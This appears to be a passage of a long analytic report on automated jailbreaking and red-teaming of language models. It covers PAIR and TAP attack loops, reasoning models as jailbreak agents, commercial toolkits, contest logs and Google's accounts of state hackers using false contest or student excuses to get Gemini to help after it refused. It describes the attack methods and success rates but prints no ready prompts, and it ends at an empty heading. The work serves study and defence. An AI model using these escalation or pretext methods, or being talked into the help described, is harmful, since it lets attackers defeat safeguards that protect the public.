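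The PAIR researchers also tried ten popular hand-written templates from jailbreakchat.com, a website that collected them. On average, a template succeeded on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 3% of requests to GPT-4. These figures overstate PAIR's lead, because each template had one try per request and PAIR had up to 90. An attacker who tried all ten templates would have done better than the average template.

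The choice of judge also changes the results. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three people on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the people most often (88%), but it counted 16% of the failed attacks as successes. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, counted only 7% of them as successes but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount, so PAIR may have succeeded more often than they report. A criminal who wants one answer doesn't need a judge, because they can read the reply themselves.

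### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR follows each line of attack as a chain of prompts, each leading to the next. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which turns the chain into a tree. Hyrum Anderson, a co-author, had also worked on *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*.

In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it is still working on. An evaluator model deletes any that have drifted from the original request. If the request was for instructions on cutting down a stop sign, a prompt about repairing one is useless even if the target answers it fully. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts and begins another round, so a single round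 can send up to 40 prompts. The search stops after at most ten rounds.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on 50 forbidden requests, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the share of requests for which each method found a jailbreak and the average number of queries to the target.

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries | TAP: success | TAP: queries |
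|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

These averages must include failed requests, because PAIR has a query count for Llama 2 even though it never succeeded on that model, so they can't be compared with the figures in Chao and colleagues' own paper.

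Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing one at a time and attacking GPT-4 Turbo again. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84% of requests to 48%, even though they let this version restart 40 times. When they stopped deleting off-topic prompts, the rate fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Only ten prompts are kept after each round, so off-topic ones can crowd out all the useful ones.

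When Llama Guard checked GPT-4's replies and replaced any it classed as unsafe with a refusal, TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with 90% without the filter.

Both teams cut off the target's reply at 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. A success therefore means the model had begun to give forbidden help, which may be much less than usable instructions. Results also vary with the requests and the judge. Mehrotra and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama 2, a figure they take from Chao and colleagues. In Chao and colleagues' main results, which use different requests and Llama Guard as the judge, the figure is 2%.

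### What a loop leaves in a log

Perplexity filters will let most of these prompts through, and Mehrotra and colleagues regard readable attacks as the more serious threat for that reason.

The number and timing of queries are better evidence of an automated tool than their wording. If someone ran PAIR with its published settings against a commercial chatbot, the log would show up to 90 separate one-message conversations, all asking for the same forbidden thing in different words. They might all arrive within a minute or two, faster than a person could type them.

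But an attacker can also run the loop locally on an open model and paste only the successful prompt into the commercial one. The provider would then see a single fluent message. Of the prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's. Mehrotra and colleagues found a lower rate for TAP, with 7 of its 49 Vicuna prompts working on GPT-4, and none of GCG's 50.

Some people also get help from a model without using an automated loop. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of why and how people attack language models, describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 participants from different backgrounds. Some wrote their own prompts or adapted existing ones, while others asked a model to help design them. People with no special training managed to jailbreak the models. Participants who ask a model for help pass messages between two chat windows by hand,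 a task that PAIR's program automates.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP need a program to manage the conversations, score the replies and choose what to try next. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in a hidden draft before they answer, may make most of that program unnecessary. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Nature Communications, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four such models a single written instruction and left them to talk to nine target models without further help.

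Each conversation began with a greeting and ran for ten turns. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and the targets included GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Unlike the target in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless questions and lead up to the forbidden one. The 70 requests covered seven categories, including weapons, drugs and cybercrime. Three judge models rated every reply from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a jailbreak.

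The study is best known for its 97.14% success rate, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counted as successful if any attacker got a score of 5 from any target. With four attackers and nine targets, each request had 36 chances. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would have succeeded at least once. The 97% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often one attacker would succeed against one target.

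The rates for individual attackers and targets are more useful, although each still combines several pairings. Across all nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a jailbreak for 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Across all four attackers, 90% of requests succeeded against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o, 34% against o4-mini, 33% against Llama 3.1 70B and 2.86% (two of 70) against Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of this activity would look unremarkable in a log. Replies rated 5 made up 7.89% of all replies in the cybercrime category, the highest share, and 2.31% in the drugs category, the lowest.

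The attacker models behaved quite differently. Qwen3 235B often announced its strategy to the target, although it was instructed not to, and sometimes confused its role and began arguing for safety. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop, or even refuse to continue, once it had succeeded. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. Someone who wanted the forbidden content would therefore have to choose the attacker model with some care.

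Hagendorff and colleagues also ran two control experiments. When they sent the 70 requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most jailbroken replies, on about 4% of requests. They then used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker for ten of the requests. Only four of its 900 exchanges scored a 5, and they conclude that reasoning is essential to a high success rate.

That conclusion is probably too broad. Mixtral and Vicuna are not reasoning models either, and both were effective attackers in PAIR and TAP. Reasoning alone was clearly not enough for Qwen3 235B. The control shows only that the non-reasoning model failed when given this one instruction with no program around it. Reasoning seems to replace the surrounding program that earlier loops needed.

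The attackers also had some human help. Their instruction listed persuasive tactics, such as flattery and educational or fictional framing, and the researchers had refined it through extensive testing. The researchers found that the attackers mostly used the listed tactics and showed little creativity beyond them. A preprint of the study, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), reports that the three judges agreed only moderately after correcting for chance (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.516). The researchers could not check whether all the harmful answers were correct.

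As a defence, they also tested adding a fixed safety instruction to every incoming message. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, this left only five jailbreaks in 900 exchanges. They did not measure how much the instruction would reduce the model's usefulness to honest users.

Even with these reservations, the study is evidence that attackers need less skill than previously estimated. Someone with access to two chat models and a well-written instruction can run a multi-turn attack with almost no code. However, all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best-defended one resisted nearly every attack.

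### An agent that assembles the attacks

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent from their security company, Dreadnode, that also automates the choice of method. A tester describes a goal in plain language, and the agent selects from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scoring methods, runs the attacks and writes a report. The attacks include PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, a Microsoft method that moves from harmless questions to harmful ones over several turns.

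In the main test, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with a success rate of about 85%. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, one operator launched 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours. Crescendo and a relative of TAP succeeded every time. The 85% is presumably the share of the 674 attacks that worked, because the share of goals reached at least once should be close to 100% if the agent tried those two methods on every goal. Each attack may have involved many messages.

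The result shows impressive convenience, but it is weak evidence of what the agent could do to a leading chatbot, because Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025. Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks, so a bias in that model would affect both steps. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that his team had made no formal comparison with expert human testers, who in his view still did better on subtle or novel attacks. A comprehensive assessment would take days, not three hours. The phrase "from weeks to hours" in the paper's subtitle is an estimate by people who built the product, made without a comparison group.

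Dheekonda also reported that the model running the agent sometimes refuses to prepare the attacks because it classifies the operator's goal as harmful. The team used Kimi 2.5 because more strictly trained models declined to help with sensitive categories. Criminals would face the same obstacle, and those who want a well-guarded commercial model to run the loop may have to jailbreak it first. They can avoid the problem by choosing a more permissive model.

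He argued that the techniques were already public, so the agent mainly changed who could use them and at what scale. He accepted that easier access for testers also means easier access for attackers.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has built its own attacker-model loop for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published on 15 July, describes a model trained to find vulnerabilities before release, because human testing could not keep pace and the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt towards the intended malicious result, dropping attacks that fail. OpenAI trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which models improve by competing against each other.

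ThreatCluster's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Model Enhances AI Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an aggregated news item, reports that prompt injection against GPT-5.1 succeeded 84% of the time for GPT-Red and 13% for human testers. These widely repeated figures are not jailbreak rates and are not comparable with the 85% for Llama Scout.

The comparison with people also depends on what the rates measure. If they are shares of attempts, GPT-Red was far more successful per attempt. If they are shares of scenarios broken at least once, part of its lead could come from making more attempts than a person can in the same time. The human testers' time and pay would matter too. *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a reposted trade article, adds that, according to OpenAI, multi-turn and image-based attacks still need people.

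According to the same article, training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red cut failures on the hardest benchmark to a sixth, and the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This shows that a well-funded laboratory can automate injection very effectively. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so its main effect on attackers so far may be that they face models already trained against a strong automated attacker.

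### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Anyone can download the general red-teaming toolkits, and using them requires much less knowledge than building an attacker-model loop. Dheekonda and colleagues list garak, PyRIT and promptfoo among the most widely adopted. Their account is useful, but they have a stake in it because they present their own agent as an improvement on all three. Dheekonda also helped create PyRIT.

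garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, is the closest to a conventional vulnerability scanner. Its probes send prompts from dozens of categories, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, bias and false statements. Detectors then check the replies for signs that an attack worked, and the operator runs everything from the command line. This kind of tool answers the question of which known attacks a model still falls for.

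PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team. It can run TAP and Crescendo as well as single prompts, and can convert a prompt into another form, such as a translation or an audio clip, before sending it. A scorer, which may be a language model, a content filter or the operator's own code, then rates each reply as true or false, on a numerical scale or by category. PyRIT works with models from providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

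promptfoo began from a broader purpose, the evaluation of applications built on language models. The operator writes a configuration file naming the system to test and the kinds of attack to run, and promptfoo generates the prompts and grades the answers. Because the file can be run again after every change to the application, this arrangement suits a company that wants to catch a fault before its customers do.

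All three therefore send at least some attacks automatically, but they don't all search in the same way. A scanner that sends a fixed set of prompts automates only the sending, while a PyRIT run of TAP also automates the writing. Readers of a report that somebody "used PyRIT" can't tell from that phrase whether the writing was automated too.

Toolkit makers pick up new research quickly. Promptfoo's *Autonomous LLMs Jailbreak Models*, an entry in its catalogue of published attacks, summarises Hagendorff and colleagues' study and lists 14 models as evaluated there. The list wrongly includes GPT-4.1, which served only as a judge, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which the study mentions only as the attacker in other researchers' work. The entry could mislead a security team that used it to decide whether its model was vulnerable.

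In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) of Southeast University in Nanjing ran PyRIT's version of Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B as a baseline for their own framework, also called AJAR. PyRIT succeeded on 87.5% of 200 forbidden requests and AJAR on 91.0%. AJAR succeeded on 22 requests where PyRIT failed, and PyRIT on 15 where AJAR failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The free toolkit therefore performed about as well as the new research system, at least on a small open model. Dreadnode's engineers have also built some of PyRIT's prompt converters into their agent.

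### Mantis, a loop built by an individual

Independent enthusiasts also build attacker-model loops. *Mantis*, by unclej4ck, describes one that grew out of an earlier tester by Soufiane Tahiri, which sent a fixed set of attacks and scored the refusals. After using many such tools, unclej4ck came to think that their scores mostly measured whether a provider had already patched the listed prompts. He objected that "a real attacker does not work from a list", but he offers no evidence about real attackers and is describing how he thinks a skilled one would behave.

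Mantis borrows the attacker and judge from PAIR and multi-turn escalation from Crescendo, and adds a diagnosis of each refusal. It applies simple rules to the timing, wording and any partial answer to classify the refusal as coming from a filter, the model itself or monitoring of the whole conversation, then picks its next strategy accordingly. Across 15 models, it attributed about 3,800 refusals to the models' own training and about 700 to conversation monitoring. These are guesses made from outside the system, and a provider could have filters that leave no visible sign.

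unclej4ck's results differ by model. Models whose only protection was their training gave way in about two rounds when he reframed the request. Claude gave way only to attacks over six or more turns. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted both approaches until he wrote strategies especially for it. His automation still depended on a person who studied the failures and supplied new ideas, which Hagendorff and colleagues' largely uncreative attackers could not do.

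His mistakes with the judge show how a reported success rate can be wrong. An early version used one model to decide whether an attack had worked and produced convincing false positives. He now uses two evaluators and counts a finding only if both agree. One sees the attack and the reply, and the other sees only the reply and decides whether it is harmful in itself. In one logged case, the first evaluator, which knew the attack's goal, was 90% confident of success while the other saw nothing harmful, so the program kept attacking instead of recording a success. By default, both evaluators are the same model with different instructions, so they can share a bias, as unclej4ck acknowledges. Dreadnode's setup deserves more suspicion because the attacker model was also the judge.

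Mantis is good evidence that an individual outside a university or a large company can build and run a capable attacker-model loop, but it isn't evidence of crime. It records findings as a professional tester would and keeps the classification from Tahiri's tester, which sorted its tests by a public list of risks for language-model applications. unclej4ck published the design along with the embarrassing runs.

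### Telling a tester's traffic from an attacker's

The documented users of these loops and toolkits are company red teams, security firms, academics and one independent builder, all of them testing models. Like the designers of suffix searches, they did not set out to examine what criminals send to models, so the fact that they don't mention criminal users is very weak evidence that there are none.

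Server logs could be used to identify an unmodified toolkit fairly well. The fixed prompts in garak's code are public, so a provider or honeypot operator could compare them with incoming messages. A match would show which tool was used but not the sender's purpose. Help Net Security notes that automated testing closely resembles automated attack and that tools for detecting either remain underdeveloped.

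The pattern of requests may be better evidence of purpose. A tester wants coverage, so a typical toolkit run moves through many unrelated kinds of harm and ends in a score. Someone who wants to use the answer would probably stay on one subject, stop when the model complies and then ask practical follow-up questions. However, Grok 3 Mini's persistence in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment looked much like this, and a careful red team might imitate it. To be sure, an investigator would need to know who controlled the account and what they did with the reply.

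## Contest players and paid testers: how many automate

Contest logs give a rough idea of how attractive automation is when there are few obstacles to it. The most detailed logs come from Crucible, a free website run by Dreadnode, the security company whose agent selects and runs attacks for testers. Players solve Crucible's puzzles by recovering a secret string, called a flag. In a typical puzzle, a chatbot's instructions contain the flag and an order not to reveal it. Other puzzles connect the model to a database or a command line, or ask the player to make it produce an exact phrase. Players can type prompts into a chat window or send them from their own programs, and Dreadnode supplies sample Python code for the second method.

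Mulla, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of Crucible's logs, up to 21 March 2025. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles. Half of these people sent 18 prompts or fewer, while the busiest sent 37,698. The researchers report that only 5.2% of users automated their attempts, and that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. They also found that manual approaches, when successful, were 5.2 times faster.

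### How the study recognised a script

Mulla and colleagues used the logs to infer whether players had used a script, rather than asking them, because they doubted the answers would be reliable. They divided the logs into sessions, each a run of prompts from one player to one puzzle with no gap longer than five minutes. A session with more than 1,000 prompts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer counted as manual. These rules labelled 7,603 of the 19,823 sessions, and the researchers labelled another 159 by hand.

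They then trained a classifier on the labels to score the remaining sessions. It relied mainly on the number of prompts, the variety of internet addresses they came from and the regularity of their timing. For the sessions that scored highly, they used the language models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o to classify whether a program had sent the prompts.

This procedure marked 868 sessions as automated, or 4.4%. Of the two judges, Claude flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. According to the paper, a session counted as automated if either judge flagged it, but that rule would give a total of at least 881, so the description must leave something out. Mulla and colleagues think they probably mistook some regular typists for scripts. The procedure could also miss automation, because a script that sent eight prompts would count as a person.

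The logs therefore show which players automated sending prompts, but not which players automated writing them. In one session, a program sent 614 variations on a database query before the model output the flag. Mulla and colleagues describe other automated sessions as brute force, pattern matching or evolutionary search, but they don't count how many players used an attacker model in a loop or searched for an adversarial suffix.

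### What the percentages count

Each success rate is the share of player-puzzle pairs in which the player solved the puzzle. A pair counts as automated if the player used a script in any session on that puzzle. The player used only scripts in 160 of the 347 automated pairs, and 76.9% of these succeeded. In the other 187, the player also typed prompts, and 63.1% succeeded.

The paper's "5.2% of users" is a share of player-puzzle pairs. The player counts for the 30 puzzles add up to 6,627 pairs, and 347 of those, or 5.2%, were automated. The paper does not give the share of people who automated, but it is between 0.7%, if 12 players scripted nearly every puzzle, and 21%, if 347 players scripted one puzzle each.

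Automation accounts for a much larger share of prompts. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts in an automated session and 8.0 in a manual one. These cannot be averages per session, because 868 automated sessions of that size would add up to about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total recorded on the platform. If they are averages per pair, the total comes to about 214,200, almost exactly the recorded number. In that case, the 5.2% of pairs that involved a script produced about 77% of all the prompts.

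The same logs can thus show that very few people automate and that those few account for most attacks. This may also be true of the total that Microsoft published for LLMail-Inject.

The claim about speed is the weakest of the three. The median solution took 11.6 minutes with a script and 1.5 minutes by hand, a ratio of 7.7, not 5.2. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 22 minutes for all successful players, longer than both, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. Time is also counted from a player's first prompt, so it includes writing a script after failing by hand but not writing one beforehand. As Mulla and colleagues point out, a player who can solve a puzzle in five minutes has little reason to write a script, so the scripted solutions come disproportionately from harder puzzles.

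### Which puzzles favoured scripts

Pairs that involved a script had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles. The table shows some of the clearest cases in each direction.

| Puzzle | Task | Players | Share using a script | Success by hand | Success with a script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| popcorn | Read a protected database table | 26 | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| deeptweak | Adjust a prompt until the output meets set criteria | 33 | 48% | 0% | 56% |
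| turtle | Make a model run forbidden commands | 87 | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| puppeteer3 | Make a model produce a set phrase | 336 | 10% | 52% | 72% |
| bear4 | Extract a secret from a chatbot's instructions | 492 | 8% | 84% | 95% |
| extractor | Extract protected knowledge | 831 | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| librarian | Read a protected database table | 82 | 5% | 41% | 25% |

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic exploration, while people do better on puzzles that need a creative leap. The table offers little support for this. *popcorn* and *librarian* set nearly the same task, yet scripts did much better on one and worse on the other. Many of the numbers are also tiny. Five per cent of the players on *turtle* is about four people, three of whom succeeded, and on *librarian* it is also about four, one of whom succeeded.

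Nobody solved *popcorn* or *deeptweak* by hand, and about half to four-fifths of the players on these puzzles used a script. Players who rarely automated elsewhere apparently did so when manual attempts failed.

### Whether scripts caused the success

The per-puzzle figures rule out easier puzzles as the explanation for the gap between 69.5% and 47.6%. If players who used scripts had succeeded as often as players who typed by hand did on the same puzzles, about 48% of their pairs would have succeeded, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

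Persistence better explains part of the gap. Short sessions counted as manual, so the manual group includes everyone who sent a few prompts out of curiosity and left, while hardly any casual visitors could end up in the automated group. Of all users, 41.1% never solved anything. A fair comparison would be between the scripts and people who typed several hundred prompts, but the paper doesn't include one.

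Skill probably explains some of the gap too. Players who can write a script to attack a chatbot are likely to know more about chatbots, and might have done better by hand as well. The lower success rate of players who mixed scripts with typing is consistent with this, since some of them presumably turned to a script because they were stuck, whereas those who used only scripts may have started with a method they trusted. Mulla and colleagues have no record of players' experience, so they cannot separate the effect of the script from that of the player's skill. An experiment that randomly assigned players to use scripts or not could separate the two.

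The puzzles also differ from the systems that criminals attack. Most ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, which were already old or small by the end of the study. The forbidden output was usually a short string, which a program can easily recognise, whereas checking whether a reply contains working malware is harder. Crucible also let one player send 37,698 prompts. A commercial provider can limit or close an account, which removes a script's main advantage, its ability to keep trying.

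Dreadnode sells automated testing, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's advice to treat the low use of automation as an "untapped opportunity". The paper contains no sign that this commercial interest distorted the counts.

The finding that few people automated is better supported. At most a fifth of players used a script that left a visible pattern, even though they had sample code, risked no punishment, and faced no limit on attempts strict enough to stop the busiest of them.

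### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, the company that released nanoGCG, runs larger contests with cash prizes. In one, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor, it invited the public to make AI agents break their own rules, for example by leaking a patient's records. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes across 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. Its results post describes an interface for chatting with anonymous agents and does not mention scripts.

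*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the contest, reports almost 2,000 participants, who averaged about 900 attempts each. A keen person could type that many by hand, at 30 a day for a month. But the average cannot show whether players used scripts, because a few very high totals can raise it. On Crucible, such totals raised the average to 128 attempts per player, while the median was 18.

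Five entrants tied at the top of the leaderboard with 924 successes, and speed decided their order. The contest set 44 forbidden behaviours, and 924 is exactly 21 times 44, so the five had probably achieved every behaviour on all the models that counted. The winning methods suggest how a person could do this by hand, although it looks like the work of a program.

The most common successful attacks imitated new system instructions, faked reasoning in which the model had already approved the request, or pretended that a new session had begun under different rules. All of these are readable text of the kind people write by hand. The researchers also found clusters of nearly identical prompts that worked on several behaviours and models. One was a template with a gap for the harmful request, and it succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. An entrant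 with such a template can paste it and change a few words for each behaviour, which gives much of the benefit of a script without the work of writing one.

A later Gray Swan contest dealt only with prompt injection. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts through a web interface, about 585 each, and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled entrants appear to have had a disproportionate effect on the results.

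Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates sent to the same model and scenario before counting anything. This makes sense for measuring models, but it also removes one of the clearest signs of a crude script. Their contest also gave entrants more help than a real attacker would have, since entrants could read the conversation they were inserting text into and knew exactly which action to aim for.

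Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which model developers use in their own evaluations, yet the contests have continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the injection contest up to August 2026. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supports using people because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the target, so a fixed set of tests soon becomes outdated. This reasoning doesn't rule out programs that adapt, but it suggests that developers and governments still expect people to find things their programs miss.

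### A label for automatic attacks

One contest does have a published figure for "Automatic Attacks". In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers then labelled the 1,364 conversations by technique. They labelled 51 conversations (3.7%) "Automatic Attacks", and 12 of these succeeded. That success rate of 23.5% was the highest for any label, ahead of 17.2% for attacks that gradually fill the conversation with misleading material and 15.1% for role-play and fictional scenarios.

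The label covers strings that earlier researchers had found by automated search, which the organisers let students try. The students had neither the time nor the equipment to run a search themselves, so the figure measures how often they pasted in ready-made triggers of the kind GCG produces. It is a rare record of people using such strings without computing them, and it shows that some will do so when a teacher permits it and the strings are easily available.

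The success rate is uncertain because it comes from only 51 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 37%, a range that includes the rates for several of the hand-written families. Minerva is a small model from a university group, so the result is weak evidence about leading commercial chatbots. Giarrusso and colleagues plan a second contest that will cover automated and optimisation-based attacks better.

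### Microsoft's testers

Paid testers choose their methods for different reasons from contest players. They test many products to a deadline and have to report how likely a fault is, so they routinely repeat tests. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experience of Microsoft's AI Red Team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024.

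The Microsoft team's second lesson is that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose evidence concerned phishing pages, wrote that "real attackers don't compute gradients". Microsoft added "they prompt engineer" to adapt the slogan to language models. In the team's operations, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better.

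The operations they describe show why a tester may not need a better string for the model. In one, the team learned the names of a product's internal functions by writing injections by hand in a language for which the model had little training data. Another injection made the product write a script that ran those functions and sent out private user data. In another operation, a model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on a picture.

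Bullwinkel and colleagues also state that hand-written jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than adversarial suffixes do. They give no count, so this is the impression of well-placed professionals.

Microsoft's testers rejected gradient-based attacks as mostly unnecessary, but they routinely use other automated methods. The same paper reports that fully manual testing became impractical as the number of products grew, and that PyRIT, the team's toolkit, led to a major shift towards testing supported by automation. Testers can use it to repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works.

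The team automates only part of its work. Language models can judge whether a reply contains hate speech, but the team brought in specialists to judge replies about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. People also decide which risks matter and how to combine several weaknesses. The paper does not give the share of operations that used PyRIT or compare the success rates of PyRIT and manual attacks, so it is evidence that professionals automate but not of how much they gain by automating.

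### People and programs against the same defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted each attack to the defence it faced and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whose developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

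They used GCG only once, against a jailbreak defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time. An attacker model that they trained by rewarding successful prompts reached 98% on the same defence. For prompt injection they relied on an evolutionary search, an attacker-model loop that keeps a varied collection of attempts instead of one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new versions. A second model scored these from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising for the next round, up to a limit of 800 queries.

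The researchers also held a contest with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants typed injections into a text box on a website and watched the agent's response. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus its token count, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200, so entrants had a reason to keep shortening prompts that already worked.

At least one entrant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that appeared in both the contest and the search. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%). Nasr and colleagues conclude that people remain a valuable complement to automated attacks.

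The 100% is the combined score of all the entrants, however. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, which makes a high total likely, as with the 97% that Hagendorff and colleagues reported. The search ran once, although its results varied a lot between runs. Only three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two entrants did worse than the search.

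Other differences between the two sides affect the comparison in opposite directions. When a defence used a detector, the search had access to the detector's confidence score, while entrants did not know that a defence might be present. On the other hand, people could choose how much effort to spend on each scenario, and some may have given up early on difficult ones. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that some inexperienced entrants used scripts to submit the same prompts repeatedly, which they regard as ineffective. In Crucible's logs, however, scripts were used mostly by people who succeeded.

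The two studies seem to disagree about whether automation helps, but they measure different things.

| | Crucible | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "automated" | A person used a script at least once on the puzzle | A program searched without a person guiding it |
| Main targets | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, guarding secrets | Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and others, with added defences |
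| Success by hand | 47.6% of player–puzzle pairs | 100% of scenarios for all entrants together, 75% for the best individual |
| Success with automation | 69.5% of player–puzzle pairs | 69% of scenarios, in one run |

The two studies mostly agree if Crucible's results are counted for the crowd rather than for each player. As a group, Crucible players who only typed solved 28 of the 30 puzzles, and those who used scripts solved 29. Crowds working by hand did very well in both studies. The results for individuals are also similar. Automation beat the average Crucible player and two of the three entrants who completed the other contest, but not the best of the three.

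Automation could considerably help an unskilled attacker who works alone. But such an attacker doesn't have to write prompts by hand or run a search if someone else has already published a prompt that works.

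## What Google and Anthropic report about attackers on their models

The state hackers whose jailbreak attempts Google described in January 2025 mainly used prompts that other people had published. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) calls the attempts on Gemini, the company's chatbot, basic. Computer Weekly reports a "handful" of cases, including one in which a state-backed group copied public prompts into Gemini. Fortune (2025) reports that a group tried several such prompts to get Python code for an attack. Some hackers reworded a refused request or sent it again. Google saw no original or persistent attempts at prompt attacks. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that hacking groups from more than 20 countries had misused the chatbot without finding a new technique.

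This is good evidence of its kind, because Google can read what people send to Gemini. By January 2025, GCG and PAIR had both been public for more than a year, and a state agency could easily have afforded to run either. But the sample is only a handful of cases, and a team that looks for jailbreaks will find the famous ones first. Google could more easily miss a prompt that an attacker model wrote and refined in a loop.

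### Excuses that worked

By November 2025, attackers were lying to Gemini about who they were. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a hacker with links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The hacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which security specialists break into practice systems, and Gemini gave helpful advice. The hacker later began many other requests with the same excuse, including some for help with phishing and with attacks on particular email services.

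Google's other example is an Iranian state group it calls TEMP.Zagros, which ran into refusals from Gemini while developing malware. Its members posed as a student finishing a university project or as the author of a paper on cybersecurity. They also gave Gemini a script that contained the address of their control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Attackers this careless are easier to catch, so they probably make up a larger share of Google's cases than of all attackers.

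After Gemini refused once, the hacker got past the refusal with one new message claiming to be a contest player. Google points out that the same questions would be innocent if a real contestant asked them, and Gemini could not verify the claim. The hacker only had to think of a person who might reasonably want the answer, so using another model to write and retry prompts would have saved very little work.

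### What Google means by a direct attack

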